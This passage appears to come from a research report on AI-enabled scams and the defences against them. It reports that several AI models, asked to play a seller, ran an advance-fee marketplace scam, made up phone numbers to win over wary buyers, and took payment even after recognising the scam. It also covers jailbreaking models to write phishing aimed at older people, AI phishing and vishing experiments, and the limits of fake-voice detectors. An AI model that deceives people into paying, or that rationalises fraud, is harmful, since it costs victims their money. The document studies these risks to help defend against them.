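The high cost of talking to each target also protected people by making fraud risky for the scammer. Herley describes a scammer who has $10,000 and spends $20 per attempt, when one target in a thousand will pay. The money runs out after 500 attempts, with about a 60% chance that none of them succeeds. At $0.50 per attempt, the same budget covers 20,000 attempts, which yield 20 victims on average.

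Scammers can also learn from those victims whom to approach next. Herley thought scammers could learn to recognise likely victims only by first finding many of them. He modelled a scammer who could tell a likely victim from an unlikely one 90% of the time and whose gain from each victim was 100 times the cost of an attempt. When the share of people who would pay fell tenfold, from one in 100,000 to one in a million, the number this scammer could profitably defraud fell about a thousandfold. In the $500 example, cutting the cost of a conversation from $20 to $0.50 raises the ratio of gain to cost from 24 to about 1,000, so rare victims become worth looking for.

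Herley's argument still applies to any resource that remains scarce. A scammer may need a person to take over for a final phone call, or may have only a few mule accounts to receive the money. A plausible letter also draws in more people who eventually recognise the scam and report the account. Scammers with cheap chatbots may therefore still want to put off sceptics, though less than before. But one of Herley's suggested defences, wasting scammers' time with decoys who never pay, is much less effective when each wasted conversation costs the scammer a few cents.

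### Do people fall for AI-written emails?

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* tested spear phishing attacks, which are tailored to their targets, as well as detection. The researchers recruited 101 people through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group received ordinary spam, toned down until email programs accepted it. Human experts wrote the second group's emails. For the other two groups, an automated tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote the email. In one of these two groups, the researchers could correct the result.

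| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked | Time per email | Estimated profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% | 15 minutes | −$0.80 |
| Human experts | 54% | 30 minutes | $1.20 |
| AI alone | 54% | 1 minute | $98 |
| AI with human corrections | 56% | 4 minutes 24 seconds | $40 |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. This shows that they beat ordinary spam, but not that they were as good as the experts' emails. The comparison also tested more than writing, because the AI emails drew on details such as a person's recent projects and collaborators, while the experts' emails were tailored only to the kind of work or study people did. Experts with the same details might have done better, but they would have needed even more time.

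The last column uses the global average wage and assumes that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment of $136. The researchers found no credible payment rate for phishing, so they used the typical rate at which visitors to legitimate shopping sites buy something. Under these assumptions, an email earns about $1.70 whether an expert or the AI writes it, and almost all of the difference in profit comes from the 29 minutes saved. The estimate leaves out the work of turning a click into money, which the researchers say probably makes the profits too high.

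The scammer also has to build the tool, which the researchers estimate takes 260 hours of a programmer's time, or about $16,000. At the middle conversion rate, the tool would pay for itself after about 9,900 emails, compared with about 2,800 if 7.9% of clicks lead to a payment and 46,000 if 0.6% do. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes the same trade-off for attacks on software, where an attacker usually needs many victims to recover the cost of preparing the attack. If preparation becomes cheaper, a single large company or small town could be worth a tailored campaign.

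A test on older people found much lower click rates. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent one to three AI-written emails to each of 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link in at least one, and 12 of the 268 emails (4.5%) succeeded. The researchers included no human-written emails, so the test can't show whether AI made the volunteers more likely to click.

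The result is close to the 12% for ordinary spam in the university test and far below the 54% for tailored emails, which suggests that personal details won more clicks than fluent writing did. But the two groups differed in age and in many other ways. The older volunteers also knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days, which Heiding and Lermen think may have made them more careful than usual.

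These two experiments counted clicks, but Chen and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on AI-written phishing and found that few measured whether people clicked, disclosed information or paid. Most judged whether the text looked convincing. The review warns against treating fluent text as evidence that an attack works. One study it covered found that phishing emails written by people worked better than those written by AI.

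### Phone agents, false friends and cloned voices

A phone call leaves the victim less time to think, and until recently it always needed a human caller or a recording. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested ViKing, an automated agent for vishing (phishing by phone) that held spoken conversations by itself. The researchers asked 240 people to play a company secretary, and ViKing got 124 of them (52%) to reveal sensitive information, such as a password or the chief executive's direct number. Of the first 60 participants, who were told only to act professionally, 46 gave something away. Among participants given a clear warning, about a third still did.

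The secrets were invented, so participants had nothing to lose by giving them away, and some may have thought a helpful secretary would reveal them. A real employee could be more careful. The numbers also don't show whether a human caller would have done better or worse.

Investment and romance scams depend on trust that builds over weeks. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people exchanged messages with two partners for seven days, believing both were human. One was a language model set up to text like a person. Participants rated the AI partner more trustworthy, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human partner.

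Each participant dealt with both partners, which makes the comparison stronger than one between two separate groups. But 46% of 22 people is about ten and 18% is four, so a few different decisions would have changed the result considerably. One human operator's skill may also have mattered a great deal. Agreeing to a small request in a study is very different from sending someone one's savings. Still, seven days of credible conversation is closer to how these scams work than a single email, and the AI had no trouble as the days went on.

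Voice cloning lets a scammer sound like someone the victim knows. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), 300 people judged whether short clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, which is better than guessing but not reliable. In the same study, people often mistook a clone for the speaker it imitated.

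A listener with that accuracy would be a poor fraud detector. If 10 calls in 10,000 used a cloned voice, the listener would correctly suspect about 6 of them and wrongly suspect about 3,260 of the real ones. People in the study also knew they were listening for fakes. Someone who answers the phone and hears what sounds like a crying grandchild has no such warning, and may not consider that the voice could be fake.

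Listeners did worse in a newer, much smaller study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026). Its 22 participants each judged 16 scam recordings and got 37.5% right, when guessing would give about 50%. Those who had previously learned about phishing still got an average of 9.6 out of 16 wrong. Participants relied on cues such as emotion and hesitation, which speech software now imitates well. The two studies used different software and different scripts, so the gap between their results doesn't prove that voice clones improved that much in two years. Individual scores ranged from 2 to 14 out of 16, so a few listeners could also have pulled the average down.

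### Will a chatbot run a scam if asked?

Most of these experiments used tools that researchers had built for the purpose. A scammer who couldn't build such tools would probably start with an ordinary commercial model and tell it what to do. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested ten current models this way, using a common scam on sites like Facebook Marketplace in which the seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers.

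The instructions told each model to get the buyer to pay for delivery and never used the word "scam". Squire used no tricks to get around the models' safeguards. Each model played the seller in 120 conversations, with a second copy of itself as the buyer. The four types of buyer ranged from a trusting one to a guarded one who disliked sending money to strangers.

| Model playing the seller | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Agreed to payment on delivery |
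|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0 | 89 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Buyers paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the seller's third or fourth message. In the rest, the buyer walked away or nothing was settled.

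The guarded buyer was the only type that regularly resisted. When the seller went along with the scam, this buyer paid in 21% of conversations, compared with 87% to 92% for the other three types. The guarded buyer wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found again, and some models made it up. Kimi invented a phone number for this buyer in 16 conversations and received the money in all 16.

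Counting refusals alone would be misleading. Sonnet, GPT and Opus hardly ever refused, but Opus usually agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, which protected the buyer as well as a refusal would have. Sonnet and GPT mostly agreed to this only when the guarded buyer pressed for it. Squire therefore recommends scoring a model by what happens to the other person's money.

Recognising the scam didn't reliably stop a model from carrying it out. In 472 conversations, the model playing the seller identified the arrangement as a possible scam in its messages or written reasoning, and in 133 of these it took the money anyway. In one case, Sonnet reasoned that the seller did "intend to deliver" the furniture, which did not exist. Muse sent buyers clear warnings, but some of the buyers, played by the same model, treated the warning as an attempt to hijack their instructions, and one of them went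 on to pay.

The 1,200 conversations cost about $18 in total, or 1.5 cents each, including the buyer's side, which a real scammer would not pay for. By the earlier formula, a scam that takes only $35 per victim would break even if one conversation in about 2,300 ended in a payment. If each conversation took $20 of human labour, 57% of buyers would have to pay for the same scam to break even. The scammer also needs marketplace accounts that survive moderation and a way to move the money, which the 1.5 cents does not cover.

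The 61% figure is weak evidence of how often real people would pay, because Squire designed the buyers to be persuadable and their instructions mentioned a simulation. The same model also played both seller and buyer, which makes it hard to tell whether the seller was persuasive or the buyer was gullible. Some models may have behaved better because they suspected a test. Their reasoning showed this suspicion in 90 of the 934 conversations where Squire could read it. The study's main finding, that eight of the ten models willingly went along with the scam in almost every conversation, is harder to explain away.

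### What scammers have done with it so far

Some criminals do use generative AI. Heiding and Lermen cite a report in which OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks that used its models, and a similar account from Anthropic. Reuters, their partner on the study, documented workers in South-East Asian scam compounds who had to use chatbots on their targets. A company's list of closed accounts shows that misuse happens, but it omits users the company missed and those who ran a model themselves. It also doesn't show how much more the scammers earned because of AI.

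Changes in scam messages are equally hard to interpret. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of scam texts posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in messages that ask for a reply instead of a click. The timing is consistent with AI being a cause, since ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. But the researchers couldn't tell AI-written texts from human ones, and scam compounds staffed by people were growing in the same period. Reddit users may also have become more interested in this type of scam.

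Figures for losses to AI-enabled fraud depend heavily on how it is defined. Chen and colleagues cite $10.3 million in reported losses from phishing that involved language models in 2025, about 0.05% of the $20.9 billion in cybercrime losses reported to the FBI that year. That surely understates how much fraud used AI, because victims can rarely tell whether a model wrote a message.

A broader definition gives a much larger figure. Barracuda attributed 14% of business email compromise messages to AI in April 2025. If those messages caused the same share of the losses, AI was involved in about $430 million of the $3.05 billion that Americans reported losing to this fraud in 2025. But "involved" may mean only that the scammer used a chatbot to correct the grammar. Neither figure measures how much less victims would have lost if scammers had no AI.

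Total losses reported to the FBI show no clear sign of an AI effect either. They grew by about 145% between 2020 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released, and by 61% over the next two years. AI may have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off, but the figures are also consistent with AI having made little difference so far.

In the clearest individual cases, the scammer imitates someone the victim knows. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video meeting in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) lists this case alongside a $243,000 fraud on a British energy company in 2019 and a $35 million fraud in 2020 that combined a cloned voice with forged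 emails.

The Arup loss is about 200 times the average loss in a business email compromise complaint, but under 1% of what Americans alone report losing to that fraud in a year. The attackers in these three frauds chose targets who could approve enormous payments, which would have justified a great deal of human work, so the cases don't show that AI has made such attacks cheap. They also don't show how often the technique fails, because cases become famous when the sums are large and somebody discovers the imitation. They do show that seeing and hearing a colleague is no longer good evidence that the colleague is there.

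### Stopping the model or stopping the money

Developers can build models that refuse to run the marketplace scam, as Grok's 120 refusals show, and a refusal at least inconveniences scammers with little technical skill. Companies that host models can also monitor their use. Thousands of nearly identical conversations with different buyers would be easy to notice, and the company could close the account.

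The main objection is that a scammer needs only one model to comply, and can reword a failed request or try another model. Heiding and Lermen sent 40 requests for scam messages aimed at older people to each of six models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to comply, but with each of the other four, at least one way of asking produced the message at least 70% of the time.

Some of those alternatives are beyond any company's control. Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM, Nemotron and Qwen, which mostly ran the marketplace scam as instructed, are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and run them on their own or rented computers, where nobody can monitor the conversations or close the account. Schneier and Raghavan predicted this in 2023, when developers adapted a leaked model from Meta to run on laptops. Refusals by the best commercial models would matter more if scams needed those models,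 but the free-furniture scam evidently doesn't.

Stricter refusals by AI models would also block some honest requests, without stopping a scammer who can describe the task innocently. The study comparing AI with human experts found that models often refused explicit requests for phishing emails, but that the same emails were easy to get by other means. The researchers argue that only the sender's intention separates a good phishing email from a legitimate one. A charity's appeal, for example, may also contain a deadline, a personal detail and a link.

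Opus's behaviour in the marketplace test suggests a way around part of this problem. If a model refuses to take payment before delivery, it doesn't need to judge whether the seller is honest, and an honest seller loses little by being paid on delivery. But the rule has to suit the particular transaction, and it doesn't protect people from models whose developers haven't built it in.

The other response is to leave the model alone and focus on later steps such as email filters and bank checks. A bank can question a suspicious transfer without knowing whether a person or a machine deceived the customer. One volunteer who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. Better writing by the scammer would not have changed how that payment looked to the bank.

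This argument is strongest for large payments. A bank can afford to call a customer about a $50,000 transfer, but not about every $35 one. Britain's refund rules also let payment firms deduct up to £100 from each claim, which is more than the delivery fee. When people had to do the talking, a $35 scam was hardly worth running, so the lack of protection mattered less. At 1.5 cents per conversation, it may be worth running at a very large scale, and banks are least able to help with payments that small. A marketplace would be better placed to help because it can see one seller having the same conversation with hundreds of buyers.

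*Scam GPT*, a report highlighted in Schneier's *Use of Generative AI in Scams* (2025), argues that technical measures won't be enough without changes in company behaviour, law and the social conditions that leave people vulnerable. Heiding and Lermen propose that the law should require AI companies to look for misuse and could make them liable for losses that better safeguards would have prevented.

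Liability seems to have made some of Britain's worst payment firms act. It would be harder to assign to AI companies, because people can rarely tell from a scam message which model wrote it. Strict liability would also fall on the companies that can monitor their customers, and scammers could respond by switching to downloaded models that nobody monitors.

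## Can defensive AI catch AI-run scams?

Phone filters normally act before anyone speaks, so they can't use what the caller says. Newer tools use AI to analyse the conversation or the caller's voice, and must work quickly. *SENTRY* (2026), a proposal for detecting fake voices as a call crosses the network, notes that by the time anyone analyses a recording, the conversation is over and the money is gone.

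### Warnings during the call

Google's Scam Detection analyses a call on the recipient's phone and warns them if the conversation resembles a known scam. If a caller asks for gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. Pixel 9 and later phones use Gemini Nano, a language model small enough to run on the phone, and older Pixels use simpler models. The feature is available on Pixel phones in 12 countries. Some recent Samsung phones support it too, according to *Scam Detection could be coming to Galaxy S27* (Siddiqui, 2026).

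A similar tool checks text conversations in Google Messages, and another reads the notifications of other messaging apps on Pixel phones. These tools run on the recipient's phone, so they can also check encrypted messages.

Google has published little about how well these protections work. Its *Staying One Step Ahead* says Android protects users from over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but that total includes ordinary spam and doesn't separate correct warnings from false alarms. It also describes an IT professional who took a call that displayed his bank's number. The caller knew his name and address, and he hung up only when the warning appeared. This shows that the tool can work, but a company naturally publicises its successes. Google's *Use Scam Detection* says the feature isn't fully accurate and can't detect every scam call.

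*Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (Eren, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on a small set of 100 recorded conversations, some of them scams. The models detected scams better from transcripts than from audio. Automatic transcripts worked about as well as ones corrected by a native speaker, so a phone could presumably convert speech to text and discard the sound.

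A detector also has to balance accuracy against early warning. In the first half-minute of a call, a scammer posing as a bank sounds much like a bank. The evidence is much clearer once the caller asks for a transfer, but by then the victim may believe the story. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) cites earlier research that found this trade-off. Updating the warning as the call develops is one way to reduce it. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) proposes a model that follows the conversation through the stages of a scam, and reports that the model raised people's suspicion during scams and kept it high.

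Detectors that read transcripts have known weaknesses. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) reviews studies in which language models missed many scams, learned from biased data and invented details. The data can also make detection look easier than it is. One Korean collection that researchers use pairs 609 phishing calls with 609 everyday conversations. A model that can distinguish a fake prosecutor's call from a chat between friends may still be unable to tell a fake bank's call from a real bank's.

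### How many warnings are right?

Half the calls in that Korean collection are scams, but on a real phone line scams are rare. Suppose 200 of every 100,000 calls are scams, and a detector catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of honest calls. It would flag 190 scams and 1,996 honest calls, so only about 9% of its warnings would be right. In a test where half the calls were scams, about 98% of the same detector's warnings would be right.

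The effect of a warning is easiest to see in terms of odds:

odds after a warning = odds before it × (share of scams flagged ÷ false alarm rate)

A warning from the detector multiplies the odds of a scam by 47.5 (95 ÷ 2), but those odds start at 1 to 499, so they only rise to about 1 to 10.5. Even if the false alarm rate fell to 0.2%, about half the warnings would still be wrong.

The share of correct warnings rises much faster if the phone uses other information as well. Scam Detection ignores calls from the user's contacts, for instance. Suppose that 80% of honest calls come from contacts and no scams do. Suppose also that a second signal, such as recent complaints about the number, is present in 80% of scams and 5% of the remaining honest calls:

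| What triggers a warning | Scams flagged, out of 200 | Honest calls flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector, on every call | 190 | 1,996 | 9% |
| The detector, ignoring contacts | 190 | 399 | 32% |
| The detector, ignoring contacts, if the second signal agrees | 152 | 20 | 88% |

Requiring both signals brings this improvement but also raises the number of missed scams from 10 to 48. A rule that ignores contacts would also miss a scammer who spoofs a relative's number.

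The calculation assumes that the signals are independent, which they often aren't. A genuine call from a bank's fraud team may come from an unfamiliar number, mention a suspicious payment and urge the customer to act quickly. It could set off every signal at once, so the remaining false alarms would include some of the calls that are most harmful to interrupt.

### Waiting for the payment

Defenders can save their strongest response for when money is about to move, rather than demand more evidence before every warning. Suppose that 20 of the people on the 190 flagged scam calls then transfer money to a new payee, and that one in 200 of the 1,996 flagged honest calls, or about 10, also involves such a transfer. A bank that delayed only these payments would hold up 30, two-thirds of them scams. The other 2,156 flagged calls would bring at most an on-screen warning.

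Catching a scam payment made during a call requires the bank or the phone to connect the call with the payment. A bank's scoring model runs on the bank's own computers and typically compares the amount, payee and device with the customer's usual behaviour. It has no access to the call's audio, but the customer's phone can detect that a call is in progress.

Google (2025) described a pilot with the British banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut that uses this information. If a customer opens the banking app while sharing their screen with an unknown contact, the phone warns them and offers to end the call and stop the sharing with one tap. The warning doesn't depend on what anyone says, so better writing or a better voice doesn't help the scammer get past it. A family member calling from a new number to help with the app would also trigger it.

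Google has since added other checks that don't depend on the conversation. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reports that Android checks with participating banks' apps whether the bank placed a call, and hangs up if it didn't. Phones also blank out login fields and payment screens during screen sharing, a protection Google was extending from apps to web pages.

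### Machines that answer the phone

Some assistants answer unknown callers, ask who is calling and why, and let the user decide whether to take the call. Google's Call Screen and Samsung's AI Call Screening both do this (Sholtz, 2026, *These Android Phones Have Built-In Spam Call Protection That Actually Works*). In *Robot Operator* (2026), a Taiwanese research project, a household robot answers the phone and runs a fraud-detection model on the call.

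An assistant that screens calls usually hears only the start of each one. That is probably enough to expose a recording that can't answer a question, but not a person who lies convincingly. Language models can answer questions too, so the assistant should catch a smaller share of automated calls as more scammers use these models. Some honest callers will also hang up on the assistant, and a clinic or courier may not try again.

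Honeypots provide the best evidence on how much robocallers reveal when something responds to them. A passive honeypot misses most of the content of robocalls that wait for a reply. Prasad and colleagues found that 66.8% of calls to the interactive honeypot RRAPTOR contained more than 10% audio, compared with 42% at the passive Robocall Observatory. They base their claim that interaction yields up to 60% more call audio on this comparison.

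The gain from interaction may be smaller than that. RRAPTOR also recorded for longer, up to 90 seconds compared with 60 for the Observatory. When the researchers also required at least five seconds of audio, RRAPTOR's share was 36.3% and the Observatory's was 25.5%, making RRAPTOR's about 42% higher.

They also measured how many calls depend on a response. Of the RRAPTOR calls that they could group by recording, 33.2% matched a campaign at the Observatory, but only 18.2% had nearly identical transcripts there. The other 15% began the same way and then diverged, seemingly depending on what the honeypot did. A honeypot that can hold a conversation should collect more information from such calls, including the payment instructions that come near the end.

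Time-wasting bots use the same ability to keep a scammer busy. The bot poses as a potential victim, hears everything the scammer tells it and can run on a phone company's servers. If a scam operation pays its live callers $2.25 an hour, ten wasted minutes cost it about 38 cents, and the caller also loses the chance to talk to a real victim.

Bots that waste scammers' time do much less damage when AI runs the scam. In Squire's marketplace test, a whole written conversation between two models cost 1.5 cents. Speech costs more, but a scammer's software can hold many calls at once, so a wasted call doesn't stop it from calling someone else. The bots may then be more useful for gathering information. If one persuades a scammer to name the account where the money should go, the bank holding that account can investigate it.

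### Detecting a cloned voice

Other detectors examine the sound instead of the words. Speech-generating software leaves small irregularities in the audio, and the detector scores each recording by how strongly it shows them. The operator chooses how high a score must be to count as fake. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real voices wrongly flagged. A perfect detector has an equal error rate of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

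A detector with a good equal error rate can still raise too many false alarms to be usable on a phone line. At a rate of 5%, it would flag almost 5,000 of the 99,800 honest calls in the earlier example. The share of fakes caught at a fixed, low false alarm rate is a better measure, but fewer studies report it.

Fake-voice detectors do well on clean recordings. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) had 1,768 people play an online game in which they judged whether voice clips were real or fake. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. People correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real voices, while a detector got 94.5% right overall. It did worst on fakes from systems built like language models, catching 83.7%. The detector was trained partly on public data and the clips came from public collections, so it may already have learned from similar fakes.

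The same study found that people had become more suspicious of real voices since 2021, when listeners correctly identified 72.7% of real clips. A phone that often raises false alarms could make people even more suspicious.

Phone calls remove some of the evidence that detectors rely on. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) explains that many detectors use traces above 8 kHz, which compression in mobile and internet calls discards. A traditional phone line keeps only about 300 to 3,400 Hz.

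Training detectors on degraded audio can restore much of the lost accuracy. *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested three standard detectors on clips run through six kinds of call compression. Their equal error rates rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points. After retraining on compressed audio, the detectors were stable, even with simulated data loss of up to 20% in transit. But the fakes in the test came from the same collections as the training data, so the study tested the detectors on new call conditions but not on new speech software.

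In a more realistic test, Microsoft researchers asked 80 people to role-play honest and fraudulent calls to a call centre, using ten speech tools and many kinds of phone (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025, *On Deepfake Voice Detection*). With a false alarm rate of 1%, the best overall detector, which had been trained on fakes sent through real phone calls, caught 88.2% of the fake voices fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. These results average tests on 2 to 15 seconds of speech, short enough that a warning could arrive during the call. The false alarm rate is less certain, because 1% of the 1,143 real clips is only about 11.

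The choice of training data often mattered more than model size. After training on the full range of data, a detector about 90 times smaller than the best one overall caught 89.4% of the fakes fed to it directly, although it did worse on fakes played through a loudspeaker.

New speech software causes a much bigger drop than phone lines do:

| Test | Conditions | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026* | Eight existing detectors, ten speech systems, most of them from 2025 | 29% for the best detector, 47% or worse for four of them |
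| Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* | Existing detectors on speech compressed by AI | 28.7% on average, or 12.8% for a new detector trained for the task |

In the first of these tests, every detector had an equal error rate of at least 41% on one voice-conversion system. Sharma and Wang also processed the fakes to imitate everyday handling. The best detector's error rate rose from 26.7% to 48.4% after MP3 compression but fell to 17.4% when they added loud noise. They processed only the fakes, so the detector may partly have been recognising the noise.

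The second test concerns honest callers, whose speech could be mistaken for a fake because some apps compress speech with AI. Many new speech generators build their voices with the same kind of software, so some researchers have trained detectors on AI-compressed real speech labelled as fake. Abdullah and colleagues found that these detectors often mistook ordinary compressed speech for a fake. One had an equal error rate of 1% on the original recordings and 51.2% after compression, no better than guessing. The new detector learned to treat a clip the same way before and after compression, but its 12.8% error rate is still far too high for phone calls.

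No single fake-voice detector works well against everything. Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, tested eight detectors against 17 generators one pair at a time, and results varied greatly with the generator. Detectors also struggle with deepfakes already in circulation. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a test in which a standard measure of accuracy fell by about half on deepfakes collected from social media and other sources in 2024.

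Researchers have given live phone calls little attention. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) classified 438 papers on detecting deepfakes. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 dealt with videos of public figures and 111 with audio, nearly all of it recorded in advance. Work on cloned voices in live calls was "essentially absent". The gap may be starting to close, as the testing company Podonos has released phone-quality versions of its benchmark. As of November 2026, however, nobody had published results on them (*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, 2026).

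Even the Microsoft detector would raise mostly false alarms if it checked every call. If 10 calls in 10,000 used a cloned voice, it would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 100 real voices. At the accuracy that Müller and Choong measured, a human listener would wrongly suspect about 3,590 real voices. A bank could reasonably use such a detector on callers who ask to move large sums, since an extra identity check is a small burden.

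A synthetic voice isn't proof of fraud. Pharmacies use synthetic voices for reminders, and some people who can't speak rely on them. A worker in a scam compound who reads a script aloud would pass a test for synthetic speech.

### Who else is listening?

Analysing private calls raises privacy objections. The person at the other end may not have agreed to it, and may be discussing their health or a legal case. A company or government could also adapt the scam detector to recognise other subjects.

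Google replies that all the processing happens on the phone. It says the feature stores no audio or transcripts, sends none to the company, and stays off until the user turns it on. The feature also ignores calls with contacts, which protects most personal calls. This answers the concern about who receives the conversation, but users still have to trust Google not to change the design later. Because the feature is off by default, the people most at risk may also never find the setting.

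Keeping the analysis on the phone also limits what models can do. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* sets a target of processing each second of audio in under a tenth of a second on an ordinary phone. The large models that are currently best at detecting unfamiliar fakes struggle to run that fast, though Microsoft's small detector suggests that smaller models don't always perform much worse.

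Google already uses larger models for text conversations. Pogorelec reports that an optional setting in Google Messages uses models in the cloud to judge conversations with unknown senders. Google says the data is encrypted and that nobody else, including Google, can see it. Another way to protect privacy is to remove personal details from a transcript before it reaches the model, and *One Size Fits All?* proposes a tool that lets users adjust how much it removes.

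### Who gains more from AI?

Defenders see far more attempts than any one scammer makes. A large phone company or bank can learn from thousands of victims, and honeypots collect scams that nobody reported. Once a company trains its model to detect a new script, the model can protect every user. A scammer who invents a better story usually helps only their own operation until others copy it.

Scammers can choose when to attack and can practise first. Mao and colleagues note that attackers can query detectors in use or build approximations of them. Anyone can also buy a phone with Scam Detection to practise on. Language models make this practice easier. Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025) found in *Talking Like a Phisher* that rewording transcripts with commercial language models lowered the accuracy of voice-phishing classifiers by up to 31%. However, the classifiers were simple and relied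 on word counts, and nobody tested whether the reworded calls would still persuade a victim.

Scammers also need only some of their calls to succeed. In the earlier example, AI cut the cost of a conversation from $20 to $0.50. If a detector warns 95% of victims and all of them hang up, the scammer pays for an average of 20 conversations to get one that nobody interrupts. That costs at most $10, half the price of a conversation before AI. If rewording the scam cuts the detector's catch rate to 65%, the cost falls to about $1.43. The detector therefore offsets much of what the scammer saves by using AI, but only while it stays accurate.

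Keeping a detector secret makes it harder for scammers to practise against it. A scammer testing a bank's model learns little more than whether a payment went through, and each test needs an account that the bank might close. *SCRIPTMIND* ran its model only on a closed police network and didn't release it. But secrecy also stops outsiders from measuring how often a detector is wrong, and customers already have few published figures to judge by.

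Defenders also need to update their detectors quickly. Most of the speech systems that defeated the detectors in Sharma and Wang's test were about a year old or less, and none of the detectors had been trained on them. When a speech system is public, defenders can generate fakes with it as soon as it appears and retrain their detectors on those. With a private system, they can't start until somebody recognises a call that used it.

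## Can provenance marks and verified identities stop impersonation?

Provenance marks are signed data or hidden watermarks that the maker of a picture or recording adds to indicate where it came from or that AI made it. Fake-voice detectors instead rely on traces that speech software leaves by accident. Other methods verify the caller without analyzing the voice.

### A signed photo, from camera to screen

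The main standard for signed data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The data goes by the name Content Credentials. IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), from a standards body for the news industry, explains how the system works. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street:

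1. The camera calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the picture changes. It signs the hash with a private key, along with details such as the time.
2. The photographer crops the picture in Photoshop, which records the edit and signs the new version.
3. A newspaper publishes the picture and adds its own name, signed with a separate certificate that identifies the publisher.
4. A reader's software checks the signatures and recalculates the hash. If someone has altered the picture since the last signature, the hashes don't match.

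The data can be lost at any point after a picture leaves the camera. Some publishers remove it on purpose. IPTC advises them to delete all earlier credentials and sign the picture again, because the location or exact time could endanger a source. Readers then have to trust the publisher about everything that happened to the picture before publication. Website software may also strip the data by accident, or make smaller, unsigned copies for phones.

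If a reader posts the signed picture on LinkedIn, the site shows a small "cr" pin that opens a summary of the credentials. But LinkedIn strips the signed data from the copy it displays, so someone who saves that copy can't check it independently. Most other websites show nothing unless the visitor has installed a browser extension.

Signing can also fail at the source. According to *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (2026), a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, Nikon added signing to one camera in August 2025 and then suspended it because of a vulnerability. It revoked all the certificates and had not restored the service by early 2026.

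### Watermarks and false alarms

A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so stripping the metadata doesn't remove it. Software adds it by making many changes, too faint for people to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. Google adds the best-known watermark, SynthID, and Content Credentials to images made with its Gemini model, and OpenAI has announced that it will also use both. A watermark can contain an identifier that lets software look up credentials that a website has stripped.

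Detecting a watermark involves some guesswork. Many audio watermarks hide a message of 16 bits (ones and zeros), and the detector compares the bits it recovers with the expected ones. A recording with no watermark produces more or less random bits, so it matches all 16 by chance about once in 65,536 times. Compression and noise corrupt some of the bits in a marked recording, so the detector has to tolerate a few mismatches, which raises the false alarm rate:

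| Matching bits required, out of 16 | Unmarked recordings wrongly flagged | Marked recordings detected if 95% of bits are correct | Marked recordings detected if 57% of bits are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0015% | 44% | 0.01% |
| 13 | 1.1% | 99% | 4% |

These figures assume that errors in different bits are independent. A platform that checked a million genuine recordings a day would wrongly flag about 15 under the strict rule and more than 10,000 under the looser one.

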